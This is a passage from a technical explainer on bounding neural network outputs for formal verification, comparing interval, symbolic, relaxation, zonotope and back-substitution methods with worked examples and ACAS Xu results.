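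| | ACAS Xu | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per hidden layer, plain | 100 | 1,024 |
| Numbers stored per hidden layer, symbolic | 600 | 803,840 |
| Multiplications in total, plain | 26,000 | 1.3 million |
| Multiplications in total, symbolic | 156,000 | 421 million |

On ACAS Xu, symbolic propagation takes about six times as much arithmetic as plain intervals, or about as much as running the network on twelve inputs. On the digit classifier, it takes more than 300 times as much as plain intervals. This is still far less than checking up to 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, but the extra computation matters when the same network has to be bounded many times.

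Two shortcuts reduce the computation. As long as every ReLU so far has been stable, L and U are identical, so one matrix is enough. An input that is fixed in the box needs no column, because its contribution can go into the constant. If only ten pixels of a digit image vary, each expression has 11 numbers instead of 785.

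## What happens at a ReLU that may be on or off?

A symbolic interval either passes through a stable ReLU unchanged or becomes 0, with no added error, but neither step is valid at an unstable ReLU.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z has the computed range [−2, 4]. Passing z on unchanged would give −2 at the low end, where the true output is 0, and replacing z with 0 would give 0 at the high end, where the true output is 4. Neither z nor 0 ever exceeds ReLU(z), so either can serve as the lower end of a symbolic interval, and the analysis has to choose among these and other valid expressions. The upper end needs a new expression, because z and 0 each fall below ReLU(z) somewhere in the range.

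### Replacing the expression with constants

ReluVal normally concretizes at this point. It sets the lower end to 0 and the upper end to the largest value of the upper expression, which is 4 for our neuron. The result is sound, but the constants 0 and 4 contain no input variables that could cancel in later layers.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm for ReluVal makes one exception, when the upper expression is never negative. Suppose that x lies in [0, 3] and that earlier unstable neurons have left z with the lower expression x − 2 and the upper expression x + 1. The computed range of z is again [−2, 4], but the upper expression only ranges over [1, 4]. Since a ReLU never decreases, z ≤ x + 1 implies ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1. ReluVal therefore keeps x + 1 as the upper expression and replaces only the lower expression with 0. This can't happen at the first unstable neurons in a network, because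 their lower and upper expressions are still the same and are negative somewhere on the box.

### Enclosing the ReLU between two lines

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, avoid most of this loss in Neurify by using a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the ReLU's graph between the bounds on its input. For bounds l < 0 < u, the lines are

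lower line = uz/(u − l)

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l).

For our neuron, the lower line is 2z/3 and the upper line is 2(z + 2)/3. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (−2, 0) and (4, 4). The graph lies below this line between these points because it bends only upward. The lower line is parallel to the upper one and touches the graph at zero. Substituting the expressions for z turns both lines into linear expressions in the inputs, whose terms can still cancel later.

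To find the largest error of the upper line, we compare it with the ReLU on each side of zero. For negative z, the ReLU is 0 and the gap is the height of the line, which grows as z approaches zero. For positive z, the gap is

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which shrinks as z grows. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

largest gap = −lu/(u − l).

For [−2, 4], the line is too high by at most 8/6 = 4/3, while the constant 4 is too high by 4 whenever z is negative. The line's largest error is u times the fraction of the range that lies below zero, here one third, so the line improves most on the constant when only a small part of the range is negative. On [−0.1, 4], the constant can still be too high by 4, but the line is never too high by more than about 0.1.

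No other valid upper line has a smaller maximum gap. A line's height at z = 0 is a weighted average of its heights at l and u, with weights u/(u − l) and −l/(u − l). A valid upper line must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so its height at zero, and therefore its gap there, is at least −lu/(u − l). Wang and colleagues prove this in the Neurify paper, along with the same result for the lower line. The lower line's maximum gap is also −lu/(u − l), but it occurs at both ends of the range.

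A neuron with a wider range can have a smaller error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. By the formula, the largest gap is 1.8 for the wider range and 2 for the narrower one. At the input used in the example, the weighted sums are 8 and 0, and the gaps are 1 and 2, respectively.

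When a neuron's lower and upper expressions differ, Neurify relaxes each over its own range. If the lower expression ranges over [−2, 1] and the upper one over [−1, 4], the overall range is [−2, 4], and a single pair of lines has a largest gap of 4/3. Using separate lines reduces the largest gap to 2/3 for the lower expression and 4/5 for the upper one. This works, like ReluVal's exception, because the ReLU never decreases, so its value at z lies between its values at the two expressions.

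### Terms that still cancel

Kern and colleagues give an example in which a relaxed neuron keeps useful information about the inputs. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−1, 1], and two unstable neurons have the upper expressions (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. A later neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 1/2. Its upper expression is

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − 1/2 = x₁ + 3/2.

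The x₂ terms cancel, and the upper bound is 5/2. Plain intervals put each hidden neuron in [0, 2] and give 2 + 2 − 1/2 = 7/2, because they combine one neuron's value at x₂ = 1 with the other's at x₂ = −1. Replacing both upper expressions with the constant 2, as concretization does, also gives 7/2.

The bound of 5/2 is still not exact. The neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) have these upper expressions because both weighted sums range over [−2, 2]. With these neurons, the later neuron's true maximum is 3/2. Relaxation has removed half of the overestimation, and the other half comes from the gap between the lines and the ReLUs.

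### Choosing the lower line

The line joining the ends of the graph is the best upper line at every point, because any other valid line must be at least as high at both ends. No single lower line is best at every point. Every line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, but smaller slopes are closer to it for negative z and larger slopes for positive z.

CROWN, a bounding method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), uses the slope α that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The sum is linear in α, so it is smallest at one of the extremes, which is α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly (2019) uses the same rule, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca,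 Müller et al., 2024) describes the two methods as mathematically identical.

For the range [−2, 4], the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Lower end | Upper end | Largest gap below the ReLU | Largest gap above | Area enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concretization | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Parallel lines | 2z/3 | 2(z + 2)/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8 |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | z | 2(z + 2)/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 6 |

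The parallel lines minimize the largest gap between the upper and lower lines, while CROWN's lines minimize the area between them. Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN against Fast-Lin, an earlier method that is the special case of CROWN with parallel lines. They used 100 random test images on each of two networks, a four-layer digit classifier and a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both networks had 1,024 neurons per layer. The perturbations that CROWN could prove harmless were on average 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on the digits and 26% larger on the photographs, but CROWN took roughly twice the computing time. Since the two methods differ only in the lower line, this comparison measures the effect of its slope fairly directly.

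Area is only a rule of thumb, though, because the best slope depends on what the network does with the neuron's output. With x in [−2, 4], each of the outputs below has a true minimum of 0, but the lower bound depends on the slope:

| Output | α = 0 | α = 2/3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | −4/3 | −2 |
| ReLU(x) − x/2 | −2 | −1/3 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − x | −4 | −4/3 | 0 |

A slope of 0 gives the exact bound for the first output, and a slope of 1 gives it for the last. For ReLU(x) − x/2, the lower expression is (α − 1/2)x, so the bound is exact when α = 1/2, a slope that none of the fixed rules gives.

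### Tuning the slopes by optimization

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turns the slope into a variable, a technique now known as α-CROWN. Each unstable neuron gets its own α. Any values between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the search for values that raise a lower bound can stop at any time.

1. Start from the slopes that a fixed rule chooses and compute the bound.
2. Compute how the bound would change with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains neural networks.
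3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
4. Recompute the bound and repeat.

For ReLU(x) − x/2, CROWN's rule starts with slope α = 1, which gives a lower bound of −1. When α is above 1/2, the bound is 1 − 2α, so reducing α raises the bound until it reaches the exact minimum of 0 at α = 1/2.

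A linear program could instead keep both lower lines, 0 and z, at every unstable neuron, together with the upper line. The three lines form a triangle, which is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU's graph. For fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same output bound as this linear program. But Xu and colleagues point out that optimizing the slopes can do better, because the slopes in earlier layers also affect the bounds on later neurons, and tightening those bounds narrows the later triangles. A linear program can't do this, because treating the bounds as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

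In an example that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 optimization steps, the linear program's bound is much tighter than the one from CROWN's fixed slopes, but optimizing the slopes quickly gives a tighter bound than the linear program. A new linear program that uses the improved hidden-layer bounds is only slightly tighter than the optimized slopes. Xu and colleagues say the optimization is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program because it runs on graphics processors. Gradient steps may stop short of the best slopes, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

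ReLUs are a simple case because only one of the two lines can usefully vary. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that other activation functions often allow a choice of both the lower and the upper line.

### How much relaxation gains over concretization

In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report that relaxation removes on average 59.64% more overestimation than ReluVal's concretization. They don't state which networks or input boxes they averaged over, or how they measured the overestimation. Measuring it properly requires the exact range, which is hard to compute for all but small networks. The figure is therefore hard to interpret, and there is no reason to expect the same gain on another network.

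The paper compares the output widths from relaxation with those from plain intervals, so the reductions it reports include any gain that concretization alone would have produced. For 100 random digit images, each tested with five perturbation limits between 1 and 25, relaxation reduced the average width by 51% to 56%: from 111.87 to 52.22 on a network with 48 ReLUs, from 230.27 to 101.72 on one with 100, and from 1,271.19 to 624.27 on the largest, which has two hidden layers of 512.

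Wang and colleagues tested relaxation more directly by adding it to ReluVal and leaving the rest of the verifier unchanged. On the same three networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, the modified ReluVal settled an average of 15% more cases than the original. On ACAS Xu, the complete Neurify was up to 45 times as fast as ReluVal, although it was slightly slower on one of the fifteen properties. But Neurify also divides problems into cases differently, so the speedup can't all be attributed to relaxation.

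### Can a symbolic bound be looser than a plain one?

ReluVal's symbolic bounds always lie inside the plain interval bounds. The proof is by induction over the layers. Weighted sums and stable ReLUs can't move a symbolic range outside the plain interval, so only unstable ReLUs need checking. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal sets the lower end to 0, which is also the lower limit of the plain output interval. The upper end is either the old upper expression or its maximum, so it never exceeds the plain upper limit.

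At an unstable ReLU, a linear relaxation can give looser bounds than plain interval propagation. For an input z in [−1, 1], plain interval propagation gives the exact output range, [0, 1]. Neurify's lower line is z/2, which reaches −1/2, and CROWN's is z, which reaches −1. Suppose the next neuron adds 1/4 to this output. Plain intervals give its input a lower bound of 1/4, so the neuron is stable. Neurify's relaxation gives a lower bound of −1/4, so the neuron is treated as unstable and needs its own relaxation, which adds more error.

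Only one of the relaxations that Balauca and colleagues compare is always at least as tight as plain intervals. It handles affine layers exactly and uses constant bounds at unstable ReLUs, much as ReluVal does. DeepPoly is usually much tighter than plain intervals, but not always. Balauca and colleagues measure tightness by the area under a curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size. Plain intervals score 0.55 and DeepPoly scores 2.93. CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), scores 1.68. It uses plain intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN's method for the output.

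The order can reverse when a network has been trained to have tight plain interval bounds. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) compared methods on a CIFAR-10 network of this kind, using 100 images. The methods included linear bound propagation (LBP), which carries relaxed expressions forward through the layers as symbolic interval analysis does, and CROWN-LBP, which adds a final CROWN pass for the output. The table gives the verified error, the percentage of images for which a method fails to prove that the classification stays correct.

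| Method | Lower line chosen by area | Lower line always 0 at unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

LBP proved nothing when it chose its lines by area. Its average lower bound on the margin between the correct class and the others was about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for plain intervals. A lower line that dips below zero adds little error at one neuron, but that error widens the ranges in the next layer, which in turn loosens the relaxations there. Lyu and colleagues couldn't test full CROWN on this network because it needed more than the 12 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

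The last column illustrates a theorem in the same paper. If every neuron uses the same constant lines as plain intervals, CROWN and LBP reduce to plain interval propagation, and moving the lines closer to the ReLU never loosens the result. At an unstable ReLU, the lower line 0 equals the plain lower limit, and the sloping upper line never exceeds the plain upper limit. With these lines, CROWN and LBP are therefore always at least as tight as plain intervals. On a normally trained digit classifier, however, Lyu and colleagues usually got tighter bounds by choosing the lower line by area instead.

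Xie and Alanwar found a similar reversal in text classifiers trained with plain intervals. They checked whether classifications stayed the same when synonyms replaced words. CROWN-IBP certified 9% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, and plain intervals certified 38.5% to 59%. Full CROWN did much better in another of their tests, on networks whose gates control how much stored state to keep. At 64 tokens from the changed word, plain intervals and CROWN-IBP certified nothing. CROWN still certified perturbations a tenth as large as it could for an adjacent word, although each bound took nearly three minutes.

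### Keeping the tighter of two bounds

A verifier can compute both the plain and the relaxed bounds, then keep the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit. Both bounds are sound, so the exact range lies in their intersection, which is never looser than the plain interval. This adds little computation, because plain interval propagation takes only a fraction of the arithmetic of symbolic propagation.

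The intersection of the two intervals can be tighter than either one. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1/2, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the parallel lines give [−3/2, 5/2] and plain interval arithmetic gives [−1/2, 7/2]. Their intersection is [−1/2, 5/2], and the exact range is [−1/2, 3/2].

Intersecting the bounds at hidden neurons as well can show that more of those neurons are stable, and it can narrow the range over which the others need relaxing. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) does this for zonotopes, which also use parallel lines at unstable ReLUs. When separate interval bounds are available for a neuron, the method uses them to draw a smaller zonotope around the ReLU's output.

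Narrower ranges don't guarantee a tighter output bound when the slope follows CROWN's rule, because the slope can jump from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x) with x in [−4, 2], the rule gives a lower bound of 0, but on the smaller range [−1, 2] it gives −1. Balauca and colleagues illustrate the jump with ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. If w is slightly below zero, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. If w is slightly above zero, the slope is 1 and the lower bound drops to almost 0.

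Kern and colleagues prevent this by storing the larger box's bounds for both hidden neurons and outputs, and replacing a bound only when the new one is tighter. The stored bounds remain sound because a bound that holds on the larger box also holds on every part of it.

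## Why can a hidden neuron still be counted twice, and what prevents it?

Symbolic intervals make every path use the same value of an input, but they don't do this for hidden neurons, so the dependency problem can recur there. A later neuron's bound may combine an unstable neuron's upper line from one path with its lower line from another. The unstable neuron has only one value for any given input, so the bound allows for combinations that cannot occur.

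### One unstable neuron and two paths

Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and z = ReLU(x). Two neurons in the next layer compute a = 2z + 1 and b = z + 1. Both values are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing. The output, a − b, equals z, so its exact range is [0, 1].

Plain interval propagation puts z in [0, 1], a in [1, 3] and b in [1, 2], so the output lies in [−1, 2]. Symbolic intervals use 0 as the lower line and (x + 1)/2 as the upper line.

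1. The neuron a lies between 1 and x + 2.
2. The neuron b lies between 1 and (x + 3)/2.
3. The output is at most (x + 2) − 1 = x + 1 and at least 1 − (x + 3)/2 = −(x + 1)/2.
4. Concretizing these expressions gives [−1, 2].

This is no better than the plain interval. The upper limit of 2 uses z = 1 to compute a and z = 0 to compute b.

Parallel lines give slightly tighter bounds. With z between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, the output lies between (x − 1)/2 and x/2 + 1, which gives the interval [−1, 3/2]. Some of the x terms now cancel, but the error in bounding z is still counted on both paths.

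Suppose the two lines for z are a distance g apart at some input. The output adds 2z through a and subtracts z through b. If each path can use either line, the upper and lower expressions for the output are (2 + 1)g apart. If both paths had to use the same value of z, the weights would first combine to 2 − 1 = 1, and the expressions would be only g apart. For inputs, |W₂||W₁| and |W₂W₁| differ in the same way. A stable neuron has g = 0, so it adds no extra width of this kind. An unstable neuron also adds none if all its paths to the output have the same sign and the later ReLUs are stable.

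### Giving the neuron its own symbol

A fresh variable is a new symbol for a hidden neuron's output. If we write s for z, the next layer computes a = 2s + 1 and b = s + 1, and the output is a − b = s. The terms cancel before we replace s with anything, so both paths must use the same value.

The tightness of the final bound depends on what the analysis stores about s. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, store only a numerical range, from 0 to the computed upper bound on the neuron's input. In our example s lies in [0, 1], so the output bound is exact. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, also add an independent symbol at each undecided ReLU, as part of a method for computing how fast a network's output can change. They need only one expression per neuron because the lower and upper expressions stay identical.

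A numerical range doesn't show how the neuron depends on the inputs. In an example from Yang and colleagues, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], and the network's output is 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y). The ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1.5], so its output becomes a new symbol with range [0, 1.5], and the bound on the network's output is [20, 27]. Plain intervals give the same result, because the symbol occurs only once and has nothing to cancel with. CROWN's linear bounds keep x and y in the expression and give [21.2, 26], which is close to the exact range of [21.5, 26].

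Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, store linear expressions for the symbol instead. Their tool compares two networks, and its symbols stand for differences between paired neurons. Kern and colleagues use the same technique for a single network:

1. Compute the lower and upper expressions for the neuron's output in terms of the inputs, and store them.
2. Pass the symbol s to the next layer as both ends of the neuron's symbolic interval.
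3. Collect the coefficients of s in later layers, as for an input.
4. To get an upper bound, replace s with its stored upper expression if its coefficient is positive and with its lower expression if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
5. Concretize the result.

With the lower line 0, step 4 puts the output between 0 and (x + 1)/2, which again gives the bound [0, 1]. Parallel lines give [−1/2, 1]. The stored expressions can come from any relaxation, so the technique works with any valid pair of lines, including Neurify's separate lines for a neuron's lower and upper expressions.

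### Giving only the error a symbol

Zonotope methods use affine arithmetic, so the inputs stay in the expression and only the relaxation error gets a new symbol. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, present a verifier called DeepZ that represents an unstable neuron with input v in [l, u] as

z = λv + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)),

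where ε is a new symbol in [−1, 1]. The lowest and highest values of ε give the familiar parallel lines. On our example, the calculation is:

1. The unstable neuron is z = x/2 + 1/4 + ε/4.
2. The next layer computes a = x + 3/2 + ε/2 and b = x/2 + 5/4 + ε/4.
3. The output is a − b = x/2 + 1/4 + ε/4.
4. Its range is 1/4 ± (1/2 + 1/4), or [−1/2, 1].

The two ε terms have combined to ε/4, so the error counts once. The lower limit is still negative because the lower parallel line is negative for x < 0. Intersecting this bound with the plain interval of [−1, 2] doesn't help.

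A zonotope can only use parallel lines. The symbol ε has a constant coefficient, so the distance between the lower and upper lines is the same for every v. Lines with different slopes would need a term such as vε, which is not linear.

The parallel lines can have other slopes. Singh and colleagues choose λ = u/(u − l) because it minimizes the area between the lines. With λ = 0, the lines become the constants 0 and u, the same bounds that Yang and colleagues give their fresh symbol. In our example, this raises the enclosed area from 1 to 2 but gives the exact output range, which DeepZ's slope does not. In the example with x and y, DeepZ's slope gives [21.2, 26.4], which is tighter than [20, 27]. Yang and colleagues prove that, on fully connected networks, their method is more precise than zonotopes with an older ReLU rule that discards the relations between unstable neurons. The proof doesn't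 apply to DeepZ, which uses a different rule.

Error-based symbolic intervals store one linear expression per neuron and keep the errors of the relaxed neurons as separate terms, so they preserve the same kind of information as a zonotope. VeriNet, a verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, uses this approach. It passes the resulting linear description of the network to a linear-programming solver and, if the answer is inconclusive, splits the problem into cases, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) uses a similar form in which the error symbol ranges from 0 to λ|l|. In our example this gives z = x/2 + e, with e in [0, 1/2], and the output bound is again [−1/2, 1].

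### Working backwards from the output

Back-substitution starts from the neuron we want to bound and replaces earlier neurons layer by layer. It needs no new symbols because the hidden neurons serve as variables until it replaces them.

1. Write the output as a − b.
2. Replace a and b with their formulas: (2z + 1) − (z + 1) = z.
3. The coefficient of z is positive, so use its upper line for the upper bound and its lower line for the lower bound.
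4. Concretize the resulting expressions in x.

By step 3, the two occurrences of z have combined, so a single coefficient determines which line to use. The upper bound is the maximum of (x + 1)/2, which is 1.

The lines 0 and x tie under the area rule on [−1, 1], so the lower bound depends on which one is used. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), the DeepPoly paper, uses 0, which gives [0, 1]. Zhang and colleagues use x in CROWN, which gives [−1, 1]. Neither method counts z twice, so the −1 comes entirely from the lower line, and optimizing that line's slope would remove it.

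A deeper network from the DeepPoly paper shows how double counting can affect an output that only adds neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the layers compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

p = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and q = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

output = p + q + 1.

The exact range of the output is [1, 5]. The analysis bounds h₁ and h₂ below by 0 and above by (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, respectively. The neuron p is stable, while q is unstable and is bounded above by the line (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 1.

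If we propagate expressions in the inputs, p is at most x₁ + 2 and q is at most (x₁ + x₂)/4 + 3/2, so the output is at most 6. This calculation uses the upper expression for h₂ in p but its lower line in q, where h₂ has a negative weight. Back-substitution first combines the two:

p + q + 1 ≤ (h₁ + h₂) + (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 2 = 3h₁/2 + h₂/2 + 2.

Both coefficients are positive, so we use both upper expressions and get x₁ + x₂/2 + 4, which is at most 5.5. A fresh variable for h₂ alone gives the same upper bound. A symbol for h₁ would not improve it, because h₁ has a positive weight on both paths.

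DeepZ's zonotope also gives an upper limit of 5.5, but its lower limit is −1/4, compared with 1 for back-substitution. The parallel lines allow the computed value of h₁ + h₂ to fall to −1, so p counts as unstable and needs its own relaxation.

DeepPoly stores only one lower line per neuron, although 0 and v are both valid. If it stored both, each neuron with a positive coefficient could be replaced in two ways when computing a lower bound, so an expression with k such neurons would have up to 2ᵏ lower bounds after one step back.

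### What each method costs

Back-substitution must bound each hidden neuron before choosing that neuron's lines, so it works back to the inputs from each layer in turn. This takes one matrix multiplication for the second layer, two for the third, and m(m − 1)/2 in total for a network with m layers. Carrying expressions forward takes only m − 1. For an ACAS Xu network, which has seven layers including the output, the totals are 21 and 6. For a network with 50 layers, they are 1,225 and 49. Zhang and colleagues give the running time of CROWN as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons each.

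Fresh variables and zonotopes need only one forward pass, but each symbol adds a column to the matrices. The table compares the methods on the example with one unstable neuron and gives approximate multiplication counts for an ACAS Xu network, based on its layer sizes.

| Method | How later layers represent an unstable neuron | Permitted lines | Bound in the example | Multiplications, ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
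| Symbolic intervals in the inputs | Two expressions in the inputs | Any, including separate pairs | [−1, 2] or [−1, 3/2] | 156,000 |
| 20 fresh variables | One symbol with two stored expressions | Any, including separate pairs | [0, 1] with lower line 0 | At most 0.7 million |
| Zonotopes | One expression plus an error symbol | Parallel only | [−1/2, 1] | 2 million if every ReLU is unstable |
| Back-substitution | The neuron itself, until replaced | One pair with any valid slopes | [0, 1] or [−1, 1] | 2.8 million |

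The amount of computation a zonotope requires depends on how many neurons are unstable. If only a few are, it requires little more than symbolic propagation. If a fixed share of every layer is unstable, the number of symbols grows with depth, and the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers, as it does for back-substitution.

The amount of computation also depends on the number of inputs, because forward propagation handles one column per input, while back-substitution handles one row for each neuron it bounds. ACAS Xu has far fewer inputs than neurons per layer, which favours forward propagation. The digit classifier from the earlier comparison has more inputs than neurons per layer, and both methods take a little over 420 million multiplications on it, so avoiding double counting adds almost no computation there.

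Singh and colleagues point out that back-substitution can also stop at an intermediate layer and use its numerical bounds, or continue to the inputs only for selected neurons. In our example, stopping at z gives [0, 1], while stopping at a and b gives the plain interval [−1, 2].

Both forward and backward methods remain in use. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) lists VeriNet among its verifiers and uses the auto_LiRPA library for its own experiments. auto_LiRPA derives bounds automatically for many kinds of network and underlies α,β-CROWN, a verifier that builds on CROWN.

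### Why more fresh variables can loosen a bound

Giving every unstable neuron its own symbol can make the analysis slow. A later neuron's stored expressions may contain earlier symbols, which have stored expressions of their own, and replacing them one after another takes a lot of computation, especially when an analysis has to bound the same network on many small boxes. Paulsen and Wang therefore replace any earlier symbols with expressions in the inputs before they store the expressions for a new one. This removes the new symbol's connection to the earlier ones, so they can't cancel.

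We can see the effect by adding a second unstable neuron, t = ReLU(z − 1/4), to z = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1]. The output is t − z, whose exact range is [−1/4, 0]. The input to t ranges over [−1/4, 3/4], so t has the lower line z − 1/4 by the area rule and the upper line 3z/4.

If we introduce a symbol s only for z, t lies between s − 1/4 and 3s/4. Subtracting s gives an output between −1/4 and −s/4. Since s is never negative, the bound is [−1/4, 0], which is exact.

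If t also gets a symbol, its stored expressions must not contain s, so the analysis replaces s with its bounds, which puts t between −1/4 and 3(x + 1)/8. The output is now the difference of two symbols with no recorded connection. The analysis therefore combines the lowest t with the highest s and the highest t with the lowest s, which gives [−5/4, 3/4], the same as with no symbols. The second symbol has made the bound looser than the [−1, 3/4] from plain intervals, the method that needs the least computation.

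Back-substitution gives the exact range here because it goes from t to x through z. A zonotope gives a looser range, [−5/8, 1/2], because it uses parallel lines, but it keeps the old error symbol when it adds a new one. Both methods preserve the connection that Paulsen and Wang's shortcut discards.

Paulsen and Wang deal with this problem by limiting the number of symbols. If layer k has Nₖ unstable neurons, the limit is the sum of Nₖ/k over all layers, rounded down. They give the symbols to the earliest unstable neurons, because those neurons' errors have the most layers to grow through. With 30 unstable neurons in each of six hidden layers, the limit is 73 symbols, enough for all the unstable neurons in the first two layers and 13 in the third. They found that symbols alone tightened their bounds by a factor of 1.38 for the smallest perturbation they tested on a digit classifier, but only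 1.01 for the largest, and concluded that symbols work well when much of the network is stable.

Kern and colleagues identify a case where this rule works badly. If every neuron in a layer is either unstable or always zero, and all the unstable ones get symbols, no expression leaving that layer contains an input or an earlier symbol. Terms from before that layer can then cancel later only through the stored expressions.

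To remedy this, they give symbols to at most a fraction λ of the neurons in each layer, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, not the slope of a line. Neurons that are always zero don't count towards the layer's size. They choose the unstable neurons with the widest numerical ranges, because using both ends of a wide range loosens the bounds more. They give no symbols to the last hidden layer, since its neurons feed directly into the output and have no later paths that could meet.

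Kern and colleagues tested the effect on one ACAS Xu network, using the input box of the first property and a single forward pass. With no limit per layer, the upper bound improved at first as they added symbols, then became much worse. With smaller values of λ, it did not worsen this way even when they allowed many symbols.

### The 2022 experiments on ACAS Xu

Kern and colleagues then built a verifier called DPNeurifyFV, which combines fresh variables with Neurify's separate relaxations and CROWN's rule for the lower line. If the bounds are inconclusive, it divides the input box in half and bounds each half separately. They ran it on 180 tasks, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They allowed at most 20 fresh variables, set λ = 1/2, and limited each task to 60 seconds on a single processor thread.

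They also tested versions with one component removed or replaced. In the table, the times are totals for the tasks that each version decided.

| Version | Properties proved | Seconds | Violations found | Seconds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPNeurifyFV | 133 | 39.91 | 45 | 12.82 | 2 |
| No fresh variables | 124 | 1,253.53 | 45 | 137.33 | 11 |
| NeuroDiff's rule for choosing variables | 133 | 56.02 | 45 | 20.40 | 2 |
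| Without the new rule for choosing which input to split | 132 | 245.58 | 45 | 100.17 | 3 |
| Tries the centre of the box as a counterexample | 133 | 40.48 | 45 | 25.78 | 2 |

Without fresh variables, the verifier took about 31 times as long to prove nine fewer properties. The real difference is larger, because the total excludes time spent on tasks it failed to decide. Symbols make each forward pass slower, but the tighter bounds mean the verifier needs far fewer passes.

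The rule for choosing symbols mattered much less than having symbols at all. NeuroDiff's rule led to the same number of proofs and took 40% longer. Removing the rule for splitting inputs had the second-largest effect, and Kern and colleagues found that it increased proof time sixfold. The last version in the table differs from the full verifier only in how it looks for violations. It tries the centre of the box instead of the input that maximizes the symbolic upper bound, which doubled the time needed to find violations but hardly affected the proofs.

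Kern and colleagues also ran two other verifiers under the same time limit. ZoPE, which uses zonotopes and splits the input box, proved 132 properties in 124.39 seconds. nnenum, the highest-scoring tool on ACAS Xu in the 2021 competition, proved 131 in 934.11 seconds when restricted to one process. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how each tool handles hidden neurons, because the tools also split problems differently. Kern and colleagues didn't test a version with back-substitution, so the experiment doesn't show whether its tighter bounds would have justified the extra computation. The networks all have only five inputs, which makes dividing the input box practical, so the speedup may not carry over to image classifiers with hundreds of inputs.

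## How does the same idea help when two outputs or two networks are compared?

Many properties compare two numbers that depend on the same inputs. For example, a classifier picks the class with the highest score. To prove that it picks class A everywhere on an input box, we have to show that the margin, which is A's score minus another class's score, stays positive for every other class. If we bound the two scores separately and then subtract the bounds, we repeat the x − x error at the last step, even if we tracked every dependency up to that point.

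### The margin as one expression

Suppose a classifier has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], and the scores A = 3h + 1 and B = 2h. The margin is A − B = h + 1, which is at least 1, so A is always the higher score. Plain interval propagation puts h in [0, 1], A in [1, 4] and B in [0, 2]. Subtracting the ranges for A and B puts the margin in [−1, 4], which doesn't show that A is always higher.

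We can avoid this by folding the subtraction into the last affine layer. If the two scores have the weights w_A and w_B and the biases b_A and b_B, the margin is

(w_A − w_B)·h + (b_A − b_B),

where h is now the vector of last-layer hidden neurons. A new last layer can compute this directly, with one row for each rival class. If the hidden neurons have half-widths r, plain intervals then give the margin a half-width of |w_A − w_B|·r instead of (|w_A| + |w_B|)·r, which is never smaller. In the example, the weight on h drops from 3 + 2 = 5 to 3 − 2 = 1, and plain intervals give the exact range, [1, 2].

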